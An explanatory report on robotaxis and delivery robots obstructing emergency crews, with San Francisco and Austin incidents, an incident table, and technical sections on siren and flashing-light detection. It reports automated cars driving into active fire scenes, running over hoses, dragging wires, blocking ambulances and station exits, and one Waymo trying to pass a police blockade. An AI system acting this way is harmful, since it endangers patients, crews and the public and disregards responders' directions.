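# Driverless vehicles and delivery robots that obstruct emergency responders

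## Driverless vehicles, their remote staff and emergency crews

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Several thousand now work on city streets, and some have got in the way of ambulances, fire engines and police. Early one Sunday morning in 2026, a car belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, blocked an ambulance in Austin, Texas, while crews were on their way to a mass shooting. The car had come to pick up a passenger near the scene and stopped sideways across the road partway through a U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff, climbed in and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

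The driverless car in Austin was stationary with an ambulance behind it, and someone standing next to the car moved it. The incident raises two questions. The first is whether stopping is safe whenever a driverless car's software finds no clearly safe way forward, since a stationary car is usually harmless in ordinary traffic but can block an emergency vehicle. The second is whether remote staff, who may be in another city or on another continent, can get the car moving soon enough to help.

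### How a robotaxi drives

Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving the automated driving system. Many ordinary new cars can steer and brake for themselves on a motorway, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. A robotaxi has no such driver, and often no passengers either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without passengers. A firefighter who walks up to a stuck robotaxi may well find no one inside to talk to.

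A driverless car repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scan the surroundings. Some cars also have microphones that pick up sirens. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, such as cyclists and parked vans, with their positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates a few likely paths for each moving object over the next several seconds. A planner compares the paths the car could take, weighing the chance of a collision against traffic rules, progress towards the destination and ride comfort, and sends the best path to the steering and brakes. Every system does these three jobs, but companies divide them differently, and some train a single large network to do most of the work.

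An emergency can disrupt how a driverless vehicle recognises objects, predicts their movement and plans its own path. Burning flares and hoses across the road appear far less often in training data than vans and cyclists do. People running from gunfire, or a fire engine driving the wrong way up a one-way street, don't follow any of the paths the software rates as likely. Every path open to the vehicle may then break a rule or pass too close to somebody. Standing still then ranks as the best option, and it can remain so for minutes.

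Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of driverless vehicles, told Axios that people "have an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that machine learning is at its worst in such situations. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to developers on 8 July that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). Both men can be right, because every scene is different but a large fleet will predictably encounter many of them. By Hubbard's count, Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026, so its vehicles must meet emergency scenes all the time.

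### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue a trip, it needs to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to keep the risk of a crash low. The term is part of J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, and NHTSA cites the April 2021 edition in its reporting to Congress. A robotaxi has no driver to take over when something fails, so its own system has to bring the car to that state.

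A driverless car can reach a minimal risk condition in several ways. It might pull over to the kerb or turn into a car park, or, if a fault is bad enough, it may have to halt in a live lane. All of these can count because the concept is about crashes, and a stopped car is unlikely to hit anything. But stopping does much less for a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the car, and the case against stopping by default starts from this problem.

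A robotaxi stopped halfway through a turn may still be on its trip, waiting for a gap in traffic, and could set off again without warning. Or it may have aborted the trip and be waiting for help. An officer standing in front of it can't easily tell which, and so can't easily judge whether it is safe to step closer.

### The people behind the car

An operating company runs each fleet of robotaxis or, in some cases, delivery robots (small machines that carry food and parcels, mostly along pavements). These companies employ many people to look after their driverless vehicles.

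Remote assistants sit at screens and help when the software can't resolve a situation. Waymo told Congress that its assistants respond when the driving system requests help and give it guidance for tricky places such as construction zones, while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. The two are easy to confuse in news reports. The difference matters a lot when a car has to move right away, because an assistant can suggest a path but the software still has to drive it. Around the time of the Austin shooting, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for more than 3,000 cars. Half of the assistants were in the Philippines.

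Waymo's arrangements may not be typical. US Senator Markey, who had investigated the industry's remote operations, wrote to NHTSA in March that the companies' policies, standards and qualifications for this work "vary widely" (Markey, 2026).

Companies give first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) a hotline they can use from the scene. The officer in Austin reached it by scanning the code on the car, which is the procedure in Waymo's training guide for emergency responders. Waymo's Event Response Team handles these calls. The team is a group of the company's most experienced assistants, all based in the United States, who mainly deal with police encounters, collisions and towing.

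The last group is the field staff, who go to a car that nobody can get moving remotely and either drive it away manually or have it towed. They are the most reliable way to clear a car but generally the slowest, because they have to travel through city traffic, which an emergency tends to make worse.

### What a siren requires, and what a scene requires

States set most American traffic law, but their rules for sirens vary little. A driver who hears the siren or sees the flashing lights of an approaching emergency vehicle must give way, pull over to the right-hand edge of the road clear of any junction, and stay there until the vehicle has passed. Drivers passing an emergency vehicle stopped at the roadside must move over a lane or, if they can't, slow down. Morrison reminded developers in the July letter that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines "and even jail time".

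The driver's duty is to move out of the way first and then stop. A car that simply stops in the ambulance's path has skipped the step that helps. Human drivers in a jam often break minor traffic rules to make room, edging over a stop line or putting two wheels on the kerb. Whether a company should build software to do the same is a harder question, because the software would have to identify very reliably when breaking a rule is justified.

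Once crews have arrived, their needs override the ordinary rules of the road. A fire engine may park at an angle across two lanes to shield the people working behind it. Hoses lie across the road, and a car that drives over one can damage it or cut off a firefighter's water. Police close lanes that the map shows as open. They may send traffic the wrong way down a one-way street, or wave cars through a red light while holding back those with a green one.

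In manual traffic control, a person, usually a police officer, directs traffic by hand, and those directions override signals and signs. Human drivers are used to this, but it conflicts with what driving software has learned about treating a red light as binding. The gestures are also informal. An officer might use a flat palm, a torch, a nod, or a flick of the wrist that people on the street understand.

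Waymo has not solved this problem. In November 2026, it filed a software recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals at manually controlled intersections, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. A software recall is a formal safety-defect filing with NHTSA, usually remedied by a software update.

### Four kinds of interference

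The regulator's July warning letter reasonably grouped several failures together, but they have different causes, and a fix for one can make another worse.

The simplest way a robotaxi can obstruct an ambulance is by failing to yield when the ambulance comes up behind it or across its path. The robotaxi may detect the siren late, misjudge where it is coming from, or find nowhere to pull over. If the car eventually moves, the delay may be only a few seconds.

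Driverless vehicles have also driven into scenes where crews were already working, passing cones or flares or running over a hose, when they should have stopped short. NHTSA said it had documented multiple instances in which driverless vehicles "drove directly into active emergency scenes", and it listed flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones among the cues they had missed.

Driverless cars also stop in a lane, or across one, and stay there until somebody moves them or their software finds a path. Morrison once treated this as fairly minor. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* summarised remarks in which he classed long stops in lanes as odd but annoying, separate from more serious behaviours. That seems about right when the car is holding up commuters, but a stop that blocks a fire engine is the kind of interference he called unacceptable in July. The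 length of the delay then depends on how fast a person can step in.

A robotaxi can also block the exit of a fire or ambulance station by waiting, letting a passenger out or breaking down in front of the doors. The July letter did not mention this kind of obstruction. It should be treated separately because there may be no siren or lights to detect when the car pulls up, and the empty kerb can look ideal for a pick-up. The car has to recognise the exit from road markings or its map. A company could probably prevent most such cases by marking every station exit on its map as a place where its cars never stop, though a car that breaks down there would still be in the way.

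A single event can fall into two categories. The Austin car, for example, failed to yield because it had stopped. A developer who made the software more likely to keep driving in such a case would need to take care that it did not also become more likely to drive into an emergency scene.

### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo has the largest fleet in the United States. Its November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that a June recall covered just over 3,800, so the fleet grew by nearly a fifth in about five months. Waymo had driverless operations in 11 American cities in July, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, and was in 15 metropolitan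 areas by October, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*.

The cars are unevenly distributed. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin. Houston had about 50. A fire department in San Francisco therefore has much more experience with robotaxis than one in Houston. Waymo suspended its freeway service in November, after California banned its cars from the state's freeways, so nearly all its driving is now on local roads and minor highways.

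DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. If each vehicle kept encountering emergency crews as often as it does now, and handled those encounters no better, obstructions would also increase about fivefold.

Tesla's robotaxis had driven one million miles without a human supervisor, some 200 million fewer than Waymo's, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Amazon's Zoox also runs robotaxis in the United States.

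The other big fleets are Chinese. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to its own filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had reached 30 cities by October, according to *小马智行* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Pony.ai and WeRide together have more robotaxis than Waymo, and both are now taking them to Europe, where emergency crews have had little practice with driverless cars.

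## The main robotaxi incidents, 2022 to 2026

The best record of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews comes from San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, when Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, both operated there. Firefighters who had trouble with a driverless car filed an *Unusual Occurrence* report, which the San Francisco Fire Department uses for anything out of the ordinary. These reports run from April 2022 to 21 August 2023, and many include a note from a chief. They give only the crews' side, and a firefighter in the street could not know why a car had stopped. But officers usually wrote them within a day or so and included times and street corners, while Cruise and Waymo disclosed no counts of such events.

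### The first cases

At 4:06 a.m. on 5 April 2022, San Francisco's Engine 12 was driving along 17th Street to a three-alarm fire, one big enough to need extra crews. Its lights and siren were on when it came up behind a rubbish truck whose driver was out collecting rubbish. The engine would normally have gone round, but a driverless Cruise car came the other way and stopped alongside the truck, blocking the street. The engine could not move until the driver ran back and moved the truck, according to *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023), a filing by the city's transport agency, SFMTA.

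The Cruise car stopped, which is part of what the law on sirens requires, but it stopped in the only gap the fire engine could have used. A human driver would probably have moved forward a few metres or backed up. One official who read the report had long imagined a worse case, in which two driverless cars side by side at a red light block a fire engine behind them because neither crosses the line.

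On 12 June, a crew was pumping water to a fire through large hoses that lay across the road near Anza Street. A Cruise car stopped at the hoses, then accelerated to 10 or 15 miles an hour and drove over them. Nobody was hurt and the hoses held, but an official wrote under the crew's report, "These things are going to hurt someone." California law forbids driving over a fire department's hose, as the city noted in a letter quoted in Highways News' *San Francisco officials warn of safety dangers caused by driverless vehicles*.

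### Hoses, wires and firehouse doors

Incidents became much more frequent in 2023. On 22 January a Cruise car kept rolling towards a crew and their hoses at a fire on Hayes Street. It stopped after a firefighter shouted at it, banged on the bonnet and finally smashed a window, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site that published the fire department's reports. Two days later, further along the same street, another Cruise car drove up quickly and stopped on top of a hose, between a crew and their engine. An officer reached Cruise's operator through the car's intercom, and moving the car took five more minutes.

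On 9 February, a Waymo car nearly drove over a hose at an explosion and fire in the Sunset District while a police officer shouted at it to stay where it was.

The worst day was 21 March, when a windstorm brought down trees all over the city. Engine 41's crew had closed a block of Clay Street with caution tape and boards because trolley wires were hanging low across it. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape and caught a wire on their roof equipment. They dragged it uphill for half a block, through a second line of tape, until the tension stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power. Two Cruise employees had to come and manually back the cars down the hill. The officer noted that the cars did not seem to have detected the tape or the wire, or that they were dragging it.

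That same day, two Waymo cars came fast down a hill towards a crew who had just cleared a fallen tree, and stopped a few feet away. Another Waymo turned left across the path of a chief who was driving to a call, and stayed there for about a minute. Storms put the cars in more unfamiliar situations just when crews have the least time to deal with them.

On 9 May a Cruise car ran over hoses and a valve outside Station 2, and an official put the damage at several thousand dollars.

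Driverless cars also blocked crews from leaving their stations. On 4 May, one stopped in front of Station 36 just as Engine 36 was leaving for an alarm. The crew got out and tried to move the car but couldn't. The alarm was for a rubbish fire that another engine was already handling, so Engine 36 backed into the station. The car drove away only after that.

Station 2 had two such cases in three days, both involving Waymo cars. On 5 June a passenger left a car in front of the engine bay while the crew had an urgent medical call. An officer climbed in and spoke to a Waymo employee, who was "flustered" and took over two minutes to get the car moving. On 7 June, moving the car took more than eight minutes, and the engine never reached its medical call.

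Before dawn on 14 July, a Cruise car obstructed Truck 5 at a fire that could easily have trapped people. When the truck arrived, flames were coming out of a top-floor window of an occupied apartment building on Post Street. The car was stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the truck could have raised its main ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then set to work from the far side of the street. The car drove off once the truck was out of its way.

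### What got the cars moving

Several responders found that they could sometimes get a car moving by switching off their own emergency lights. In June, a Waymo stopped on a freeway in front of a fire engine that had its lights on, and the crew turned them off so that the car would continue. On 6 August, a police officer was guarding a crash scene where firefighters were treating another officer. He switched off his patrol car's warning lights and moved it out of position so that a Cruise car could turn round. On 21 August, a Cruise car outside a fire station blocked Truck 12 from leaving for an alarm. The crew turned off all the truck's lights, and the car eventually left.

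The crews were guessing at the cause, and switching off their flashing lights did not always work. On 11 August, Truck 12 tried it behind another Cruise car without success and had to drive over the cones of a construction site. Still, the pattern fits a car that stays stopped when it detects flashing lights. If so, an engine's lights, which are supposed to clear the road, were helping to block it. Switching them off also creates an obvious risk, since they protect people working in the road.

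Remote assistance was unreliable. On 25 April, a Waymo came face to face with Truck 11 on a street with room for one vehicle. The officer asked Waymo's remote worker to send the car into an adjacent driveway. The worker said "yes, I understand", but the car did not move, so the truck backed out and took another route. On 9 May, a Waymo attendant told an officer that neither of them could move the car, and its window started closing while the officer was still leaning in. In June, Waymo's support team could not reverse a car out of a narrow street. While Engine 1 was dealing with the car, a call came in for an unconscious patient.

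In other cases, remote staff did succeed in moving the car. At a fire on Sacramento Street in April, firefighters wedged a block under a Cruise car's tyre and phoned the company, and an operator backed the car out while an officer stopped traffic. This kept a fire officer on the phone for eight to ten minutes.

Letting crews drive the cars may have been the quickest fix. On 5 August a Waymo stopped between an engine and a burning car, and firefighters had to carry a hose full of water around it. They got into the Waymo, switched it to manual mode and moved it. The report gives Waymo's response time as 25 minutes. But earlier that year, Waymo had refused to let a crew drive a car out of a narrow street it was blocking after a medical call.

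### The fire department's objections and the August vote

By late April 2023 the chiefs were expressing exasperation in their notes. One called the cars a daily problem and suggested a formal letter to the state. Another suspected that many cases were going unreported and ordered his battalion chiefs to make sure crews reported them. In June the department stopped calling these events unusual and introduced a form titled "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". By 8 August it had 55 reports, most of them dating from May onwards. Both the order to report cases and the growing fleets contributed to the increase.

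The California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxi companies may charge for rides, held a hearing on 7 August before voting on whether to let Cruise and Waymo do so all over San Francisco at any hour. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) set out the city's case that the cars were not ready for a larger service. The city argued that a car in a crew's way should obey the crew's directions immediately, because a fire can double in size in a minute. A traffic officer can direct a human driver out of the way with eye contact and a wave, but can't safely leave a junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car. The city also noted that, when it reviewed sample incidents with the companies, both had cited mistakes by their own remote advisers.

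Waymo responded largely by citing its training of 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco's police and fire departments. It had also added the scannable code to its cars. Cruise cited its own training sessions, videos and written guide. The city replied that the training did not address the problems crews were having, and that a separate course from each company was a burden.

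I think the city had the stronger argument in this exchange. Training teaches firefighters how to deal with a stuck car, but the department objected to their having to deal with stuck cars at all. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commission that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles", in a recording that KALW (2023) broadcast.

The city wanted the commission to measure how the cars performed and let the fleets grow in steps, rather than ban them. On 10 August the commission instead approved commercial service with no limits on area, hours or fleet size, according to San Francisco. The city soon asked the commission to put the decision on hold. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had said in July that the city could handle several thousand of the company's cars, perhaps ten times as many as were there at the time. Neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly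 or held up a crew, so the public had no good way to judge the effects of such an increase.

### The ambulance on Harrison Street

Within two days, a group of Cruise cars got stuck on three streets and caused a large traffic jam. Cruise said a festival had overloaded the wireless network its cars depended on, TechSpot reported. On the night of 14 August, a driver hit a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets. The ambulance crew's two reports about that night became the most disputed documents of the period.

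Harrison Street has four one-way lanes. The crew wrote that the patient lay in the two left lanes, where a police car and a fire engine were shielding the scene. Two Cruise cars had stopped in the two right lanes, and police tried and failed to take manual control of them. Once the patient was ready to go, the crew had to find an officer to move the police car before the ambulance could leave. The patient died at the hospital 20 to 30 minutes after arriving. According to one of the reports, the delay, "no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome".

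Cruise denied that its cars had held up the ambulance. In footage that the company showed to The New York Times, one of the two cars appeared to have moved away, according to TechSpot. Cruise said the other car stayed, but traffic, including another ambulance, was passing on its right. It also said the crew left as soon as they had loaded the patient.

The two accounts conflict on whether both cars were still there while the crew loaded the patient. The crew wrote that both were still blocking the right lanes. If one had already left, the ambulance had a way out. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reprints The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) under a heading that describes Cruise as cleared by later reports. The heading is weak evidence, but the department's evidence was also weak.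 The crew didn't state the length of the delay, and according to a note on the first report, an official was still trying to find out how long the ambulance had waited.

The claim about the death is weaker still. Before the ambulance was ready to leave, the patient was deeply unconscious and gasping, with no pulse in the limbs. Doctors can rarely do much for someone in that condition, and nobody has shown that an extra minute would have mattered. The cars may well have made the crew's job harder without changing the outcome.

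### The fire-engine collision and the halving of Cruise's fleet

Three days later, at 10:23 p.m. on 17 August, a fire engine hit a Cruise car at Turk and Polk streets. The engine was answering an emergency call with its red lights and siren on, according to KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*. The car's only passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. Cruise said in its first public statement that its car had entered the junction on a green light (Fortune, 2023).

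That was not much of a defence, since a driver with a green light still has to give way to a siren. Greg Dieterich, who ran Cruise's San Francisco operation, gave a fuller explanation, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise to Cut Self-Driving Taxi Fleet in Half After Crashes*. He said that buildings hid the cross street until the car was almost at the junction, that the engine had gone through a red light and was in the oncoming lane, and that the car detected the danger and braked, but too late. All of this may well be true, but a siren can be heard round corners, and Dieterich's points about the view don't explain why the car had not slowed down in response to the siren.

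Cruise said its cars had interacted with emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. Most of those interactions were presumably uneventful, such as an ambulance passing in the other direction.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated this crash and another. The request came about a week after another state agency had lifted the limit on Cruise's fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars during the day, Associated Press' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reported. At the time, the department's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's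 *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so it negotiated a voluntary cut.

In September, Bay Area representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin asked NHTSA to collect more detailed data on both companies' cars (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023). Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian on 2 October, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

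### Waymo's "backsliding"

Waymo continued operating and grew, but the public record of incidents becomes less complete. Until California changed its rules in April 2026, the state's motor vehicle department learned of cars stuck in traffic lanes only through social media and the news. In the largest episode, in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

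In spring 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin met privately with NHTSA. WIRED reported on the discussion, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* relayed parts of it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the regulator that crews were seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". The officials complained about Waymo's handling of real emergencies and about its cars, which still froze when a scene required human judgement.

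Carroll's remark deserves some weight because few officials have dealt with these cars for longer, but it came without numbers. A larger fleet may explain some of the trouble, but growth alone would not bring back problems that Waymo had already fixed. New software may have broken something that older software did well, as often happens with other kinds of software.

First responders had to take control of Waymo cars in at least six emergencies through March 2026, including the Austin shooting, according to a TechCrunch investigation cited in TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of crews after a fatal gas explosion, DeLatte (2026) reported in June in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. That month Texas tightened its rules in response to such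 cases, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). By July, San Francisco's crews were again complaining of blocked routes and slower responses, and a city supervisor wanted to fine the companies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). NHTSA told developers in a letter that month that it had identified a "clear pattern" of interference "over the past several months".

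Cases continued after the letter. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

### The incidents in order of date

All the cases in the table are American, and most come from San Francisco, where the fire department told its crews to write up these events and a local newsroom published the reports. The absence of Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu is therefore not evidence that their cars behave better around emergency crews. The times may also overstate the delays, because a car can sit in a crew's way for much longer than it delays them. On 26 July 2023, for example, a Cruise car stood next to an engine at a fire for half an hour, but the firefighter working there still finished all his tasks.

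| Date | City | Company | Kind of interference | Length of delay | Known harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Apr 2022 | San Francisco | Cruise | Blocked an engine on its way to a fire | Not recorded | None recorded | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 12 Jun 2022 | San Francisco | Cruise | Drove over hoses in use | None recorded | None | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 22 Jan 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | Rolled towards a crew and hoses | Not recorded | Firefighter smashed the car's window | Mission Local |
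| 24 Jan 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | Stopped on a hose | More than 5 minutes | None | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 21 Mar 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise (two cars) | Drove through tape into fallen wires | Not recorded | None recorded | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 21 Mar 2023 | San Francisco | Waymo | Blocked a chief on the way to a call | About 1 minute | None; call already cancelled when the car moved | San Francisco Fire Department |
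| 25 Apr 2023 | San Francisco | Waymo | Blocked a truck in a narrow street | Not recorded; truck took another route | None recorded | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 4 May 2023 | San Francisco | Not named | Blocked Station 36 | About 3 minutes | None; Battalion 2 cancelled the call | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 9 May 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | Drove over hoses outside Station 2 | None recorded | Several thousand dollars of damage | San Francisco Fire Department |
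| 5 Jun 2023 | San Francisco | Waymo | Blocked Station 2 | More than 2 minutes | None recorded | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 7 Jun 2023 | San Francisco | Waymo | Blocked Station 2 | More than 8 minutes | Engine missed a medical call | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 15 Jun 2023 | San Francisco | Waymo | Blocked a rescue unit on the way to a patient | About 4 minutes | None recorded | San Francisco Fire Department |
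| 14 Jul 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | Blocked the ladder positions at a fire | 30 seconds, then crew worked from elsewhere | None recorded | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 5 Aug 2023 | San Francisco | Waymo | Stopped between an engine and a burning car | Not recorded; crew moved the car | Hampered firefighting | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 14 Aug 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise (two cars) | Stopped beside an ambulance at a crash | Disputed | Patient died; link to the cars disputed | San Francisco Fire Department |
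| 17 Aug 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | Collided with a fire engine | Not recorded | One passenger injured | KTVU |
| 21 Aug 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | Blocked Truck 12 in its station | "Significant", no figure | None recorded | San Francisco Fire Department |
| Dec 2025 | San Francisco | Waymo | Stopped in the streets during a power cut | Not recorded | None recorded | California State Assembly |
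| Early 2026 | Austin | Waymo | Blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting | Under 3 minutes, according to Waymo | No serious consequences, according to police | Axios |
| Reported Jun 2026 | Dallas | Waymo | Blocked crews after a gas explosion | Not recorded | None recorded from the delay | DeLatte |
| Reported Nov 2026 | San Francisco | Waymo | Tried to pass police holding back traffic | None recorded | None recorded | Woodard |

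## Recognising an emergency and obeying the people in charge of it

When a driverless car meets a moving emergency vehicle, it has to detect it, work out where it is going and get out of its way. If crews have closed a road, the car has to stay off it. If an officer is directing traffic, the car has to obey the officer instead of the traffic lights. The San Francisco firefighters' reports include failures at nearly all of these tasks, which depend on different sensors and different parts of the software.

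### Hearing a siren

A siren is often the only early warning of an emergency vehicle behind a building, since cameras and lidar need a clear line of sight. By Cruise's account, buildings hid the cross street when its car collided with a fire engine in August 2023. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour (about 11 metres a second) needs about 16 metres to stop if its software takes half a second to react and it then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. It will not stop in time if it is 10 metres from a fire engine's path when the engine comes into view. A siren audible from 150 metres away would give ten seconds' notice of an engine travelling at 15 metres a second.

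To recognise a siren, software cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. Plotted side by side, these measurements form a picture called a spectrogram. American sirens mostly sweep up and down in pitch, slowly in the "wail" and several times a second in the "yelp", and each pattern appears as a recognisable curve. A neural network trained on labelled recordings can distinguish these curves from engine noise and music.

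Many European sirens alternate between two notes instead, so a network trained only on American streets may miss them. A company moving into a new country therefore needs new recordings, and it can be hard to collect enough of them. *Frequency Tracking Features for Data-Efficient Deep Siren Identification* (2024) addresses this shortage with a method that tracks the siren's pitch over time and gives the network that track, so the network has less to learn from examples.

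False alarms limit how sensitive a company can make its siren detector. If one Waymo ride in a hundred included a false alarm, the company's cars would pull over unnecessarily about 500 times a day in California alone, sometimes in awkward places. Waiting for a few seconds of continuous siren before reacting would reduce false alarms, but it can also make the car yield late, because a fire engine can get 15 metres closer with each second of waiting.

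### Working out where the sound comes from

A car that detects a siren still needs to find out whether it is coming from behind, from ahead or from a side street. Microphones do this by timing. Sound from the left reaches a microphone on the left of the car slightly before one on the right. For a distant source and two microphones a distance *d* apart, the delay is

delay = *d* × sin(*θ*) / *c*

where *θ* is the angle between the source and straight ahead, and *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. Software measures the delay and solves for the angle. Two microphones can't distinguish a siren in front from its mirror image behind, because both produce the same delay. A third microphone, placed off the line between the other two, settles the matter.

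Microphones placed farther apart measure the angle to a siren more precisely. If timing errors amount to 6 centimetres of sound travel, two microphones 4.9 metres apart give an angle less than one degree off for a siren straight ahead. With microphones 20 centimetres apart, the same timing error puts the angle off by about 17 degrees, which could place the siren on the wrong street.

When microphones are spread around a car, the bodywork blocks some of the sound, and the sound that bends round it arrives late, so the simple equation no longer holds. Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, addressed this by bursting balloons around a full-size vehicle with eight microphones spread over 4.9 metres. Every microphone picked up the bang, a camera timed it, and the lidar measured the balloon's position.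 The team could then compare the arrival times with a known position. They gave less weight to microphones with noisy timings, such as those in the car's acoustic shadow, so they did not have to model the car's shape.

About a dozen bursts were enough for the calibration, and spreading them around the vehicle mattered more than adding more. On bursts that the team kept out of the calibration, the remaining distance error was 6.37 centimetres, close to the 6.07 centimetres that timing noise alone would produce. The array then tracked a moving sound source to within a few degrees of the lidar's measurement.

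An error of three degrees at 50 metres is about 2.6 metres, less than the width of most lanes. At 100 metres it is over 5 metres, so the software could tell that a siren was behind the car but not which lane it was in. City traffic would probably increase these errors, because horns, engines and echoes interfere with timing. As far as Seegert and colleagues knew, nobody had previously reported calibrating an array distributed around a vehicle. Robotaxi companies may well have done so privately, but outsiders have little to compare the companies' systems with.

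Locating a siren is even harder at street corners. When an ambulance is out of sight on a side street, much of its sound reaches the car through the mouth of that street or off the buildings opposite, so the siren seems to come from the opening or the wall. Software can partly correct for this with a good model of the surrounding buildings. *AcousticBEV* (2026), which uses 32 microphones around a vehicle to locate objects by sound, reviews an earlier system called ARIL, which combined microphones with the geometry of the scene to estimate a hidden vehicle's position in metres. ARIL was tested from a stationary car with only one other vehicle present, a much easier task than a robotaxi faces when approaching a busy junction. Its microphones also did not cover all directions.

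The car also needs to detect whether the siren is getting closer. A siren approaching at 20 metres a second sounds about 6 per cent higher than a stationary one, roughly a semitone, but the siren's own sweep covers a far wider range and can mask this change in pitch. A rule from navigation at sea may be more useful. If another vessel gets nearer while its bearing stays the same, the two are on course to collide. Similarly, if a siren grows louder while its angle from a moving car stays the same, that is a strong reason for the car to slow down, even before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

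### Detecting flashing lights

Once the emergency vehicle is in view, the cameras can confirm what the microphones have picked up. The software has to find a vehicle, then decide whether it is an ambulance, a police car or something else, and then whether its emergency lights are on. The last step matters because a parked police car with its lights off calls for no special response.

Detecting a flashing light takes several frames of video, because the light is dark part of the time and a single image may miss it. Colour helps, but brake lights are red too, shop signs can be any colour, and tow trucks and road maintenance vehicles also have flashing lights. Reflections in windows and wet roads make lights appear where there is no vehicle. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes a system that covers every direction around the car and adds a component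 that emphasises colour to a standard real-time object detector. It detects blue lights, the usual colour in Europe. American emergency vehicles use red, blue and sometimes white in combinations that vary by state, so a system of this kind would need retraining to work well there.

Flashing lights can also make a vehicle harder for software to detect. *PaniCar* (2025) investigated this in the cameras of driver-assistance systems, which help a human driver steer and brake. In one comparison, an object detector called SSD processed images of a vehicle from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. It identified the vehicle with a confidence of 0.98 when the emergency lights were off, but only 0.03 when they were on. Software normally discards detections below a set threshold, often around 0.5, so it would have missed the vehicle in the frame with the lights on.

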